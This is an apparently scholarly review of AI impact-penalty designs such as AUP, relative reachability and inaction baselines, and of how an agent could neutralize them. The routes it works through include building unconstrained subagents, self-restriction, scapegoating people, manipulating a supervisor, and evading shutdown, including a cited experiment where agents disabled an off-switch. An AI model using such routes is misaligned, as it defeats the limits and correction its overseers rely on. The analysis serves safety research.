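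The second assumption only simplifies the argument, which requires that the agent would do exactly as well at R with the subagent as without it. The subagent can arrange this by helping or hindering. Say the agent's attainable utility would be 90 if the subagent helped as much as possible and 0 if it obstructed as much as possible. If the subagent commits to helping with probability 0.81 and obstructing otherwise, the attainable utility is 0.81 × 90 = 72.9, the same as idling. Armstrong says it would be surprising if no behaviour between the two extremes gave the right value. Since the subagent can see which reward the agent is pursuing, it can use a different probability for each reward.

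The first of the four assumptions matters most. If the subagent couldn't see the agent's policy, it would need a single way of behaving that was neutral for every auxiliary reward, which becomes harder with each reward the designer adds. A commenter on *Appendix* accepts the move as valid but points out that Armstrong has implicitly expanded what the agent can do. His robot can now make requests of the subagent and program it with policies that depend on the whole history, not just the current state. A gridworld robot normally has only a handful of moves, but it seems fair to assume that an advanced AI system could write programs.

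Armstrong says the penalty was meant to stop the expected value of R from changing *on the assumption that the agent pursues R*. Once there is a subagent, he says, the penalty either stops the expected value of R from changing without that assumption or stops nothing. Another comment, apparently from Turner, says the agent makes the formal measurement of its power differ from its actual power, and calls this the main open problem in impact measurement.

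### Building it one step at a time

Building any real machine takes more than one action. Armstrong expects most of the debate to be about whether an agent can build a subagent without triggering the penalty at some step, and *In theory* identifies this as the part of his argument most open to criticism.

*Subagents and impact measures* works through the steps for one gridworld. The robots move horizontally or vertically, and any robot that steps on a red button triggers the auxiliary reward. The agent builds a subagent without legs in the square to its south. It programs the subagent to stand still for two turns, and to do whatever the agent wants once it's clear that the agent isn't heading for the red button. Finally, it attaches the legs and switches the subagent on.

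At every stage, the agent's quickest way to get the red button pressed is to walk there itself, unless the button is directly underneath the subagent. The subagent comes closest to helping when the button is south-west of the agent. The agent could then finish the subagent in one turn and let it step onto the button in the next, but walking there also takes two turns, so the half-built subagent saves no time. Attainable utility therefore never changes, and no step has a penalty.

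The order of the steps matters more in general than it does here. Armstrong's main requirement is that the agent design the subagent's policy first and build the machine around it. Suppose the agent could collect 10 of some auxiliary reward by itself, or 18 with a general-purpose machine ready to be programmed. As the agent assembles such a machine, its attainable utility rises towards 18. If it then installs a program that serves only the task, its attainable utility falls back towards 10. The agent incurs a penalty for each change. It avoids both penalties if the program is in place from the beginning and the agent can't easily change it.

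Materials are a harder problem. Armstrong concedes that construction will probably use up resources, and that the subagent will have to compensate the agent for them. This works if construction takes one step, since the loss and the compensation arrive together, but it works less well if construction takes many. Suppose each of four steps lowers the agent's attainable utility by 0.02, and the agent can't yet count on the finished subagent's help. The penalties come to 0.08. If the subagent makes up the loss when the agent switches it on, attainable utility rises by 0.08 compared with idling on that step, which adds another 0.08. Compensation at the end therefore doubles the penalty, and the agent would do better to leave the loss uncompensated. The penalty is zero only if every step is neutral by itself.

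Armstrong expects a superintelligent agent to be able to build a subagent without registering an impact in most situations, because this is possible in some worlds and nobody has proved it impossible in general. The extension to most situations is a guess. His gridworlds have a single auxiliary reward, and the parts lie next to the agent, which gives up nothing to use them. With a thousand auxiliary rewards, each building step would have to be neutral for all of them, before a working subagent existed to balance the effects. But building the subagent only has to beat the useful alternatives, and it could do that even if the steps were well short of neutral.

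### How far the subagent stays constrained

A subagent that has to keep its maker's attainable utility steady may not be very free. Flo, who summarized *Appendix* for the Alignment Newsletter (a digest of AI safety research), was unsure how much that commitment would restrict a powerful subagent.

Armstrong replied that the subagent can have the same objective as the agent, R0 minus the penalty, so it doesn't need a separate commitment. The penalty still refers to the first agent's abilities, so the subagent is free to become powerful itself. If the first agent's attainable utility drifts, the subagent can correct it by slightly helping or weakening the agent. One such subagent is enough, since it can build any others it needs.

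Flo objected that building a machine that will weaken the agent should itself have a large penalty, at least if the weakening is irreversible. In reply, Armstrong pointed to his later argument that the subagent has to be constrained only on its first action.

Under the basic stepwise baseline, a subagent can weaken the agent in the corridor without any penalty. Suppose the subagent is programmed to leave the agent alone if it sets off for a teleporter on the next turn, and to dismantle it if it stays put. When the agent switches the subagent on, Q_R is calculated as if the agent will set off and be left alone, so the agent's attainable utility is 72.9 and the penalty is zero. The agent then stays put, and the subagent dismantles it. The agent's attainable utility drops to 0, but its last action was the no-op, so the penalty is zero again. Flo's intuition that the weakening *should* count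 is reasonable, but this penalty doesn't count it at any step.

Flo raised a second doubt, which Armstrong's reply doesn't address. The agent's attainable utility for a reward already includes what it could achieve by building machines to pursue that reward, and for many rewards this might be most of the value. A machine that pursues one auxiliary reward is probably easier to build than a general one. So if the agent has the time or parts for only one machine, building a powerful general subagent could lower its attainable utility for every auxiliary reward, and the penalty would be high.

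The assumption that the subagent can take itself apart is a partial answer, because the agent would get its parts back. But dismantling takes time, and a ten-turn delay would reduce the value of an auxiliary reward from 72.9 to about 25, unless the subagent's help made up the difference. Flo's second doubt is therefore strongest when machines are slow to build and dismantle. Most real machines fit that description better than Armstrong's does.

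### What a rollout reveals

Everything above compares states one step after the agent's action. A comment under Armstrong's post on stepwise inaction, apparently from Krakovna, objects to this test because the stepwise baseline is meant to be used with an inaction rollout. Without one, it misses *all* delayed effects, including those of building a subagent.

A rollout detects a subagent that dismantles the agent that built it. One idle turn after the agent switches the subagent on, the agent's attainable utility is 0 in the run with the subagent and 72.9 in the run without it, so the penalty for switching it on is 72.9. Another subagent goes to the teleporter, jumps to the blue button and never touches the agent. The idle agent then stays two moves from a teleporter in both runs, so its attainable utility is 72.9 throughout and the rollout shows no difference.

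Krakovna gives two reasons why building the careful subagent isn't penalized. The agent gets the auxiliary reward only if it stands on the red button itself, and the subagent never goes near that button. If the reward counted any robot, and the subagent pressed the red button at some point, the rollout would include the press and the agent would be penalized. The agent can therefore avoid the penalty only with subagents that don't achieve any of the auxiliary rewards. Krakovna thinks this limits the problem, because the designer can choose auxiliary rewards that any subagent would trigger. One example is a reward for being in any state other than the one before the agent built the subagent. If nothing else moves, an idle agent stays in that state for the whole rollout unless it has built a subagent.

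Armstrong objected that this requires a general test for subagents. Krakovna replied that the designer only has to identify the starting state, and she seems to be right. But her auxiliary reward adds as much to the penalty for pushing a brick one square to the left as to the penalty for releasing a subagent, because both actions leave the world in a different state for the whole rollout. A fixed penalty for doing anything has the same fault. In a world that changes by itself, the idle agent would leave the starting state anyway, so the reward would no longer distinguish acting from doing nothing.

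A designer could also use a very large set of auxiliary rewards. Armstrong suspected that a rich enough set would resemble "twenty billion questions" and leave the agent unable to do anything. A commenter disagreed, saying that the set of all rewards that are weighted sums of the pixels in the agent's camera is rich but wouldn't resemble it.

### Whether the subagent can recognize a rollout

Armstrong also extended the zero-penalty construction to rollouts in *(In)action rollouts* (2020). With a rollout, the penalty depends on an imagined course of events in which the agent follows a fixed policy for a number of turns, usually idling, and then pursues only an auxiliary reward. The subagent has to keep the agent's attainable utility unchanged along that course. It can do anything elsewhere, so it matters how early the subagent can tell that the agent has left the imagined course.

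The subagent's task also depends on when it learns which auxiliary reward the agent would pursue. If it knows from the start, it only has to keep one value constant. If it learns only after the idle turns, it must stay able to adjust the value for any auxiliary reward, which gives it a reason to gain control over all of them quickly.

How easily a subagent can keep the penalty at zero depends on how the penalty adds up the rollout. One version adds up the discounted attainable utilities over all later steps of each run, then compares the two totals, so a subagent can let a rise at one step cancel a fall at another. With a discount of 0.9, a rise of 9 one step into the rollout counts for 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and a fall of 10 on the following step counts for 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, so the totals match and the penalty is zero. The stricter version compares the runs at each step before adding up, and gives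 a penalty of 16.2 for the same behaviour. Armstrong uses the stricter version to avoid the question of what the subagent knows, and still concludes that the subagent is almost unconstrained once it knows that the agent isn't following the rollout policy.

Whether the subagent can ever know that it isn't in a rollout depends on the policy the simulated agent follows. Suppose the simulated agent patrols the corridor during the rollout, while the real agent stands still. When the subagent sees the agent standing still, it concludes that it isn't in the rollout, so it is free. If the simulated agent also stands still, as in an ordinary inaction rollout, the subagent can't tell the rollout from reality. Armstrong credits a commenter called Gurkenglas with finding a flaw in his first account. In the corrected version, in *Subagents and impact measures*, a subagent never becomes completely free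 under an inaction rollout.

Armstrong had suggested a way around this, in which the agent replaces the no-op with a tiny, almost harmless movement to signal that the rollout isn't happening. A single signal shouldn't work, because the rollout for that step starts after the subagent has seen the signal and become free, so the agent's penalty for signaling includes whatever the subagent does next. A signal repeated every turn might work better. The subagent would be free only while the signals continued, and since the agent stops signaling in each rollout, the subagent would go back to keeping attainable utility constant. The agent would then be penalized only for a long series of small movements, provided that the subagent could always undo its latest step.

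Without such a signal, the rollout changes the baseline. When the agent switches the subagent on, the penalty compares two futures in which the agent idles, one with the subagent running and one with no subagent. The inaction baseline makes the same comparison, but from the beginning of the episode instead of from the creation of the subagent. Since the agent does idle afterwards, the future with the subagent is the one that happens.

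Krakovna and Armstrong both describe the effect of a rollout in this way, but disagree about how much it helps. Krakovna says the penalty for building a subagent then reflects whatever the subagent goes on to do. Armstrong replies that a limit on the power to collect the auxiliary rewards has become a limit on actually collecting them. In the corridor, neither the lone robot nor the subagent can press the red button, but the subagent can still learn to teleport, which the lone robot could not.

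## Which limits survive when the baseline is permanent inaction

The inaction baseline never contains the subagent, so once the subagent is running, the agent can't bring the penalty to zero just by idling. A stepwise baseline with an inaction rollout works much the same way from the moment the agent switches the subagent on, so most of what follows applies to it too. How much protection is left depends on whether the agent is penalized for gaining power, losing it, or both.

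### Three routes to the blue button

Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) works this out in a gridworld with two buttons. The task reward is 1 the first time any robot steps on the blue button, and the auxiliary reward is 1 the first time any robot steps on the red one. If the agent is d moves from the red button, its attainable utility for the auxiliary reward is γ^d, where γ is the discount per turn. The agent starts eight moves away, so with γ = 0.9 this utility starts at 0.43. An agent that never acts stays where it is, so the baseline stays at 0.43.

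Suppose that only gains in power count. The penalty at each step is then

max(0, V(s) − γ^8)

where V(s) is the agent's current attainable utility for the red button. This is the rectifier version of the penalty, named after the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The agent pays nothing as long as it stays at least eight moves from the red button.

The short corridor to the blue button runs right past the red one. On the square above the red button, the agent's attainable utility is 0.9, which gives a penalty of 0.47 for that step alone. Pressing the blue button after nine turns earns only 0.39. The long corridor takes 28 turns but keeps the agent far enough away. (A one-way door next to the blue button stops robots from walking back towards the red one, so arriving at the blue button doesn't count as getting close.)

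The table below assumes that the agent needs nine turns for the short corridor, the same as the subagent, and that building the subagent takes ten turns. It counts later penalties at full weight.

| Route | Turns | Task reward | Total penalty | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent takes the short corridor | 9 | 0.39 | 2.06 | −1.67 |
| The agent takes the long corridor | 28 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
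| The agent builds a subagent, which takes the short corridor | 19 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 |

Without a subagent, the agent takes the long corridor once λ is above about 0.16. Building a subagent is better than taking the long corridor at every λ, provided that construction takes fewer than 19 turns and incurs no penalty. The agent can avoid that penalty much as it does under the stepwise baseline.

The subagent passes just as close to the red button as the agent would have, but V(s) stays at 0.43 because the agent is still eight moves away. If the formula used the subagent's abilities instead, V(s) would be 0.9 as the subagent passed the button.

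For this to work, the agent has to give up control of the subagent. If the subagent would obey a shout of "go south", the penalty would be the same as if the agent had walked there itself, so an obedient subagent would have to take the long corridor.

Without the one-way door, the agent is penalized even if it takes the long corridor, because the blue button is then only a few moves from the red one. Suppose the last five squares of the route are seven, six, five, four and three moves from the red button. Walking them adds 0.83 to the agent's penalty, and each further turn on the blue button adds another 0.30. Every plan in which the agent presses the button itself therefore has a penalty, so the subagent can be the better choice even if building it is penalized too.

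### What still binds the subagent

Armstrong then moves the red button into the short corridor, where any robot going that way has to step on it. The agent starts seven moves from the button, with an attainable utility of 0.48. If the agent releases a subagent that walks straight down the corridor, the agent can obtain the auxiliary reward just by waiting. Its attainable utility rises from 0.48 to 1 as the subagent approaches the button. If the subagent also starts seven moves away, the penalties add up to about 1.9.

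So sending a subagent through the short corridor is a poor plan when λ is high. The agent should send it the long way round. This is still better than the agent walking, because without the door the agent would incur a penalty for the last part of that route, which the subagent avoids.

A variation shows how weak the remaining limit is. Suppose a robot earns the auxiliary reward only if it stays on the red button for an odd number of turns. The subagent can now go straight across, as long as it stays on the button for two turns. The agent can't avoid the penalty this way, because its attainable utility is what it would collect if it were trying to earn the auxiliary reward. It would then leave after one turn, so the penalty grows as it gets closer to the button, whatever it intends to do there.

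The lone agent must not become able to collect the auxiliary reward, whereas the subagent merely must not collect it. Armstrong also has a general proof, which comes down to the order of three quantities:

what the two machines will collect ≤ what the agent could collect ≤ what both could collect together

The agent could always do what it is going to do anyway, so its best result on the auxiliary reward is at least as good as its actual one. If the agent and the subagent both pursued that reward, they would do at least as well as when only the agent pursues it. When the subagent is above the red button in the original layout, the actual result is 0, the agent's best result is 0.43, and the result when both pursue the reward is 0.9.

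The penalty measures only what the agent could collect. If a designer caps that amount, the same cap applies to what the machines actually collect, but what they could collect together may be far higher.

### When the agent pays for losing power

The inverse rectifier version charges the agent only when its attainable utility falls below the baseline:

max(0, baseline − V(s))

If the agent has to remain able to collect a certain amount, the agent and its subagent together can collect at least that much. This helps the designer, because the pair can't become weaker than the penalty allows.

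In Armstrong's example, the red button is off the long corridor, 15 moves from the start, where the agent's attainable utility is 0.21. If the agent took the short way to the blue button, it would get too far from the red one and be penalized. A subagent can take the short way while the agent waits at the start. The agent can still reach the red button as easily as before, so it keeps everything the penalty protects, even though this looks like the same loophole.

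The difference appears when the agent and subagent have only one set of legs between them. If the agent gives its legs to the subagent, it can no longer walk to the red button, and its attainable utility depends on where the subagent goes.

- If the subagent doesn't reach the red button within 15 turns, the agent's attainable utility is below 0.21, and the agent pays the difference. If the subagent never goes there, the penalty is the full 0.21 per turn.
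- If the subagent does get there in time, the agent pays nothing on the way. But the button works only once. After the subagent has pressed it, the agent's attainable utility is zero, and the penalty is 0.21 on every turn from then on.

An independent subagent therefore triggers the penalty either way. An obedient one doesn't, because the agent could still order it onto the red button, and that option keeps the agent's attainable utility up even if the agent never gives the order. The agent can then send the subagent past the red button to the blue one.

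### When both directions count

AUP uses the absolute value of the change, which is the sum of the two versions above. In the original layout, this penalizes a lone agent on every square that isn't exactly eight moves from the red button, so the agent has almost no room to move.

The subagent with its own legs still avoids the penalty. The agent waits at the start and its attainable utility stays at exactly 0.43, so there is no gain or loss to penalise. The agent has fewer options when building the subagent takes away some of the agent's own abilities. It then needs a subagent it can partly control, because a penalty on gains favours less control and a penalty on losses favours more.

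Suppose again that there is one set of legs, which the agent gives to the subagent, and that the baseline is eight moves. The subagent has to stay within eight moves of the red button and, when ordered to go there, take exactly eight turns to arrive. If it gets the order when it is three moves away, it must spend five turns waiting. If it went straight there, the agent's attainable utility would be 0.73 and the penalty 0.30. If it had strayed to ten moves away, the attainable utility would be 0.35 and the penalty 0.08. With the one-way door, the subagent couldn't even press the blue button without going more than eight moves from the red one.

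Armstrong thinks an agent could usually manage this. He compares it to carrying very little cash but having a bank card, so that he could always withdraw more. In the general version, the subagent disables the agent with the agent's help, so that the agent can only do nothing or ask for more of some auxiliary reward. The penalty stays at zero if, for every auxiliary reward, the subagent's normal work never pushes the reward above the baseline and the subagent could raise it to the baseline if the agent asked.

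Meeting those conditions for a long list of rewards would be hard for a weak machine and easier for a powerful one, which is a problem for a penalty intended to limit power.

### Which measures lose the most

The table lists Armstrong's results for all three kinds of penalty. "Neutralized" means that a subagent can remove most or all of the penalty's intended effect.

| What the agent pays for | Example | Can it build a subagent? | Neutralized under the stepwise baseline? | Neutralized under the inaction baseline? |
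|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in the world, whoever causes them | Twenty billion questions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Losses of its own power | Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gains in its own power | AUP, which also charges for losses | Probably | Yes | Mostly |

The stepwise column applies when there is no inaction rollout. With one, the last column is the better guide.

The results for relative reachability and AUP depend on whether the designer penalizes gains as well as losses, not on whether the measure uses states or rewards. Krakovna and colleagues point out that these are separate choices, and they tested both measures with both ways of scoring. Relative reachability would have AUP's weakness if it also penalized gains, and AUP would avoid it if it penalized only losses.

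But Turner and colleagues penalize gains in AUP because people must remain able to correct the agent, and dropping that penalty would undermine this aim. An agent that is about to be switched off can keep its abilities by hiding, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage that. In an experiment by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent could disable an off-switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. Under the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, whether the measure was relative reachability or attainable utility, while agents penalized for both gains and losses left it alone.

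A subagent weakens this part of AUP. An agent that expects people to switch it off could build a subagent to carry on with the task, then let itself be switched off. The subagent might not accept correction. The agent's attainable utility would still end up as low as in the baseline, where people also switch it off, provided that the subagent left the auxiliary rewards alone.

Relative reachability holds up better against subagents because it protects the agent's options, and a subagent doesn't take those away. However, Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, argue that gaining power is enough to defeat a reachability penalty, since a powerful enough agent can take drastic actions and still keep its options open. A machine that could rebuild any vase in a moment would incur only a small penalty for smashing them all. Relative reachability's success is therefore modest, since it withstands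 subagents partly because it was not designed to prevent that kind of power.

A subagent doesn't weaken the twenty billion questions penalty, as *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* explains, because the penalty counts changes whoever causes them and the agent can't alter the inaction baseline. In a comment under that post, Armstrong remarks that with a subagent around, attainable utility roughly *becomes* twenty billion questions. If so, it becomes a poor version. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted variables broad enough that an AI couldn't gain great power without disturbing some of them. They expected each extra variable to make the penalty harder to get around, because the AI has to satisfy all the constraints at once. A designer who picks auxiliary rewards to track the agent's abilities has no particular reason to make them that broad. A subagent might then become very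 powerful before it noticeably raised any of those rewards, and afterwards it could hold them at whatever level it liked.

### Doing without a subagent

An indexical penalty depends on what the agent could do later, so the agent can lower it by restricting its own later actions, even without a subagent. Armstrong regards the subagent as a particularly clear case of such self-restriction, one that allows very fine control over the restrictions.

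In the original layout, suppose the agent can lock its steering so that it can't turn while walking. It then walks down the short corridor, past the red button, without ever being able to step onto it. Its attainable utility doesn't rise, so it collects the full 0.39 with no penalty for a gain, compared with the 0.14 it would get by spending ten turns on a subagent.

Armstrong's extreme case is a machine built around the agent. The machine is committed to obeying the agent's orders in certain circumstances that will never arise, and the agent never says anything. The agent's abilities are formally unchanged, but the outer machine is in practice the same agent with fewer restrictions.

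A ban on building subagents would therefore solve only part of the problem. The agent could lock its steering without building anything, and Naiff and Goel add that it could persuade a human to do what it wants.

### Why an agent would bind its later self

Normally, an agent has no reason to give up reward for fewer options, because it can ignore the ones it doesn't want. Armstrong (2020), in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to restrict its choices later. He considers this a defect outside a few special fields such as game theory, because such an agent can lose reward to its environment and get nothing of value in return.

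His example is another small gridworld. The blue button is eight moves east of the robot, and the red button is three squares south of the midpoint between them. As the robot walks straight to the blue button, its distance from the red button falls from seven moves to three, then rises back to seven. Let the task reward be 1, the auxiliary reward 0.5, γ 0.9 and λ 1, and let the penalty count both increases and decreases.

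Under the inaction baseline, the imaginary robot stays seven moves from the red button forever. The real robot has a higher attainable utility on most of its walk, and its penalties add up to 0.47. The blue button earns only 0.43, so the robot would rather stay put. If it could first make itself permanently unable to reach the red button in fewer than seven turns, its attainable utility would match the baseline throughout the walk, and it would keep all 0.43. It should therefore be willing to give up as much as 0.43 in reward for the restriction. The starting-state baseline gives the same result, because in this world nothing changes unless the robot acts.

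Armstrong works out the stepwise case in more detail. The robot can walk straight to the blue button, or make a detour of 46 moves that takes it up to 30 moves from the red button. It can also temporarily disable its ability to move south and then walk straight to the blue button. Disabling the move is penalized because it delays any trip to the red button, but the robot incurs this penalty only once. While the block lasts, the robot would have to wait before going south wherever it stood, so the walk itself adds no further penalty.

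| Plan | Task reward | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the blue button | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Make the detour | 0.01 | 0.44 | −0.43 |
| Block "south" for 40 turns, then walk straight | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Block "south" for 12 turns, then walk straight | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

Armstrong has the robot block the move for more than 30 turns and says this beats both other routes. With these numbers it does, but narrowly, and at γ = 0.95 the plain walk beats a 40-turn block. His conclusion still holds because 12 turns are enough in this layout, and a block that short is still the best route at γ = 0.95.

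The robot has no reason to press the red button and would never have gone south. It removes the option only because the penalty is calculated as if the robot would use it. People who bind themselves usually do so because they expect to be tempted, like someone who gives away their cigarettes.

A commenter under Armstrong's post thinks that solving this problem would bring researchers much closer to dealing with subagents. The commenter also sees a benefit in the problem, because an agent that has to restrict itself while it does its job might end up with narrow, specialized power instead of general power, which is sometimes what the designers want.

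The motive appears under the other baselines as well as the stepwise baseline, which resets every turn. Armstrong attributes it to calculating the penalty by searching over everything the agent could do. If a penalty depends only on the state of the world and a baseline, it is an ordinary reward function, and an agent gains nothing by giving up options that it could ignore. Twenty billion questions is a penalty of this kind. AUP's penalty also depends on which actions are available to the agent, so the agent can change the penalty by changing what it is able to do.

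The robot still disables the move before it sets off if the designer treats the restriction as part of the world. In this version, the robot is in a state where "south" has the same effect as doing nothing, rather than having lost the action "south". The penalty is then formally an ordinary reward function, and the robot counts as time-consistent. But the reward function now favours reaching that state, so the robot still has a reason to disable the move.

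## Whose effects should count: the agent, its subagent or other people

The obvious fix is to penalize the agent for what its subagent could do, as well as for what it could do itself. In the gridworld with two buttons, the agent would then be penalized whenever it or its subagent came closer than eight moves to the red button. Sending a subagent down the short corridor would incur about the same 2.06 in penalties as walking there. At λ = 1 the plan would score 0.14 − 2.06 = −1.92, and the agent would go back to taking the long corridor. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong writes that he would like to add the subagent's abilities to the penalty in some such way, but doesn't see how to define the extra term.

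### Robots and boulders

To use the new formula, a designer has to specify which things are subagents before the agent has built any. The designer also has to specify what each subagent could have done instead, because attainable utility depends on which actions are possible. Armstrong points out that a subagent may have no clearly defined alternatives. It could be a brainless machine that only moves straight ahead, or even a boulder.

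Suppose the agent sets a boulder rolling down the short corridor, past the red button. Applying the formula now requires calculating how soon the boulder could reach the button if it decided to turn south. That makes no sense, because the boulder's momentum fixes its path. But a subagent's program fixes its path just as firmly, and both move according to the laws of physics. Armstrong asks what is supposed to distinguish the two cases.

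A designer could count the effects of anything that chooses between options, which would include a robot but not a boulder. This would leave out a clockwork cart, though, which can press the blue button as well as any robot. The designer could instead count the effects of whatever the agent can still reprogram, but the agent could avoid this by hardwiring the program. Counting the effects of everything the agent has set in motion would include the boulder, but also a person who acts on something the agent told them.

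Armstrong feels the general problem is unsolvable, though he offers no proof. A rough test might cover most of the machines people worry about. But the agent looks for the plan with the highest score, so a rough test may only change which kind of machine it builds.

### How much control the agent keeps

The original formula already registers a subagent that takes orders, as in the two-button gridworld. Armstrong considers mainly full obedience and none, but obedience can also be partial. Suppose the subagent is just above the red button and obeys a shout of "go south" with a certain probability, and the agent loses a turn if it shouts in vain and then has to walk. With a penalty on gains over the inaction baseline, the figures are:

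| Chance that the subagent obeys | Agent's attainable utility | Penalty for that step |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.43 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.47 |

Below about 8%, shouting isn't worth the lost turn. Walking is still the agent's best way to get the auxiliary reward, so the penalty is zero. This penalty favours machines that the agent can't call back, which are probably the ones people would most want the agent to be able to stop.

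Even a subagent that takes no orders may have to react to its maker, because Armstrong's constructions often require it to notice whether the agent is pursuing the auxiliary reward. A commenter under the illustrated post thought this was circular, because the agent's best way to get the reward depends on what the subagent will do, and that depends on whether the agent is taking the best way. Armstrong replied that a crude rule is enough, such as "get out of the way if the agent starts moving". Walking to the red button is then the best way to get the reward, standing still clearly isn't, and the subagent doesn't have to calculate anything. This rule leaves the agent a little control over the subagent, but only enough to restore the abilities the agent would have had anyway, so its attainable utility doesn't rise.

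### Clinginess and scapegoating

A designer could try to avoid defining subagents by penalizing the agent for everything that happens because of it, no matter who does it. But this also penalizes the agent for what people do in response to it. Turner examined this problem in 2018, before he proposed AUP, in *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*. He calls an agent clingy if it avoids certain effects itself and also stops other people from causing them. The opposite fault, which he later called scapegoating, is getting other people to make the changes so that the agent isn't penalized.

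His example is a small forest fire in California. The agent might light the fire, persuade someone else to light it, incite someone by accident, start a chain of events that leads someone to light it, or cause it through a butterfly effect. Most people would assign blame differently in each case. But for an agent that can foresee every consequence, the cases are alike, because in each one the fire happens only if the agent acts.

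An invented example shows both faults. A robot gets a reward of 1 for completing its task, λ is 1, and knocking down a wall has an impact of 2. In the first two rows of the table, the task is to measure a room, and the measurements will prompt the owner to knock down a wall. In the last two rows, the task is to get rid of the wall.

| The robot's plan | Score if it pays for people's reactions | Score if it doesn't |
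|---|---|---|
| Measure the room and let the owner react | −1 | 1 |
| Measure the room and lock the owner out (impact 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Knock down the wall itself | −1 | −1 |
| Talk the owner into knocking it down | −1 | 1 |

If an impact penalty counts people's reactions to what a robot does, the robot can reduce the penalty by locking its owner out of the room, so that the owner can't react. Leaving those reactions out lets the robot avoid the penalty for knocking down a wall by getting the owner to do it.

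Turner first tried to avoid penalizing the agent for people's reactions. In the simplest version of his scheme, the robot compares the outcome of its plan with a simulation in which it does nothing but people behave as if they had seen it carry out the plan. Their reactions then occur in both cases and cancel out. This fails when a reaction is physically possible only because of what the robot did. Suppose the robot pushes a vase to the left, and the owner, who can break it only in its new position, does so. In the simulation the vase never moved and the owner can't break it, so the robot is penalized for the owner's decision. Turner's final version goes through the plan one action at a time, and he concludes that it penalizes the robot for its own effects and not for other people's.

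This solves clinginess but permits scapegoating, since the robot can threaten or coerce people without being penalised for what they then do. Turner asked how anyone could distinguish, without making a value judgement, between a robot forcing a person at gunpoint to break a vase and a robot doing something, after which a person decides for some reason to break a vase. He had no answer and became more pessimistic about whether a concise one exists.

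Subagents are also a difficulty because the scheme relies on the designer to identify every relevant agent. A subagent's maker is penalized for nothing the subagent does if the designer lists it as an agent, but for everything it does if the designer leaves it off, because it then counts as an object. If the designer leaves a person off the list by mistake, the robot has a reason to restrain them.

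Turner suspected that a better scheme might use something like the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a joint result among the participants according to what each one adds, averaged over every order in which they could join. If breaking the vase took both the robot's push and the owner's blow, each gets half the responsibility. But the rule splits responsibility equally in the gunpoint case too, since the owner wouldn't have acted without the threat and the robot needed the owner to strike the blow. It would also make long chains of subagents attractive, because an agent that worked through nine subagents, each of them necessary, would be penalized for only a tenth of the result.

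A commenter under Turner's post doubts that an agent must become clingy if it is penalized for people's reactions. Putting people in stasis is also a large effect, so the agent might instead avoid influencing them unduly. In the wall example, if locking the owner out had an impact above 1, the robot would do nothing.

Turner answered that he didn't know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without giving the agent a strong incentive to offset. The commenter's remarks about an asteroid illustrate the difficulty. If the agent deflects an asteroid that would have wiped out humanity, everything people do afterwards departs from the baseline, in which nobody survives, so the agent has a reason to undo its good work.

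The commenter suspects that the real trade-off is between the two inaction baselines. The inaction baseline penalizes the agent for manipulating people but gives it an incentive to offset its effects. The stepwise baseline removes that incentive but lets the agent act through people without penalty. The commenter wonders whether a combination would avoid both problems, but doesn't propose one.

Turner also worried that people who watched an AI do nothing would probably decide that the design had failed and try another. The inaction baseline would then contain a different AI, which might itself be simulating what would happen if it did nothing, and Turner couldn't see where this would end.

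### A person eating sushi

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, wrote a blog post of test cases for impact measures, three of which depend on what other people do. In the simplest, a robot is folding laundry while its owner eats sushi in the next room, and the robot should keep folding.

Measures generally pass if the agent is penalized only for changes it causes. Either inaction baseline is enough here, because the owner also eats the sushi in the baseline. Whitelisting, Turner's earlier proposal to allow only changes on an approved list, has trouble unless the list includes people eating sushi.

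Krakovna and colleagues tested a gridworld version in which a conveyor belt carries the sushi to a person. The agent has an unrelated errand and can push the sushi off the belt on its way. Krakovna explained on AXRP that one of the measures passed the test for a bad reason. It penalizes the agent for being unable to return to the starting state, but the agent can't get the sushi back to the start of the belt whatever it does. The penalty is therefore the same either way, and the agent has no reason to push the sushi off the belt, as she had expected it to.

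Without a rollout, the stepwise baseline passes this test for the same reason that it misses subagents, because it treats an owner at lunch the same as a machine that the agent built an hour ago. The inaction baseline distinguishes them, since the owner was there from the start and the machine wasn't, so it can roughly substitute for a definition of a subagent. This substitute fails when people react to the agent, because the baseline doesn't include those reactions either.

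### Talking people into a drastic act

Suppose an agent could achieve its objective best by having nanobots eat the world, and almost as well by making a sandwich. It can make the sandwich, release the nanobots, or say something that leads people to build and release the nanobots themselves. It should make the sandwich. But if an impact measure doesn't count the effects of people's actions against the agent, the agent may prefer to get people to release the nanobots.

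Filan thought every published measure he knew of passed this test. Measures with an inaction rollout pass because the world survives only if the agent keeps quiet. The commenter under *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* thought the stepwise comparison would fail to deter manipulation, partly because it would miss anything people did later. Turner replied that his simulations continue indefinitely after each action, though he had not made this clear.

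Both verdicts can be right because they concern different versions of the comparison. The commenter also notes that an agent could channel its impact through effects that are hard to model. People's behavior after a conversation may well be one such effect, and if so, even a long rollout would give limited protection.

### Steering the supervisor

In the third case, a system receives one task a day from a supervisor. One evening it predicts that tomorrow's task will probably be drastic, such as bringing on an ice age. It can wait for the task, or it can manipulate the supervisor into asking it to set the table for lunch instead.

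The right behaviour depends on whom the designers trust. If they supply the system to many users, none of whom should be making large changes to the world, there is an argument for letting it manipulate those users. But if the order comes from a trusted operator who represents a compromise between everyone it affects, perhaps as part of a project to make the planet more habitable, the system almost certainly shouldn't interfere.

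As Filan understood it, every published measure fails here by default. A commenter asked whether a stepwise baseline would pass, since it includes drastic outcomes that are already on their way when the system notices them. Filan at first said no, because an idle system would ignore the order, so carrying it out would still be a large change.

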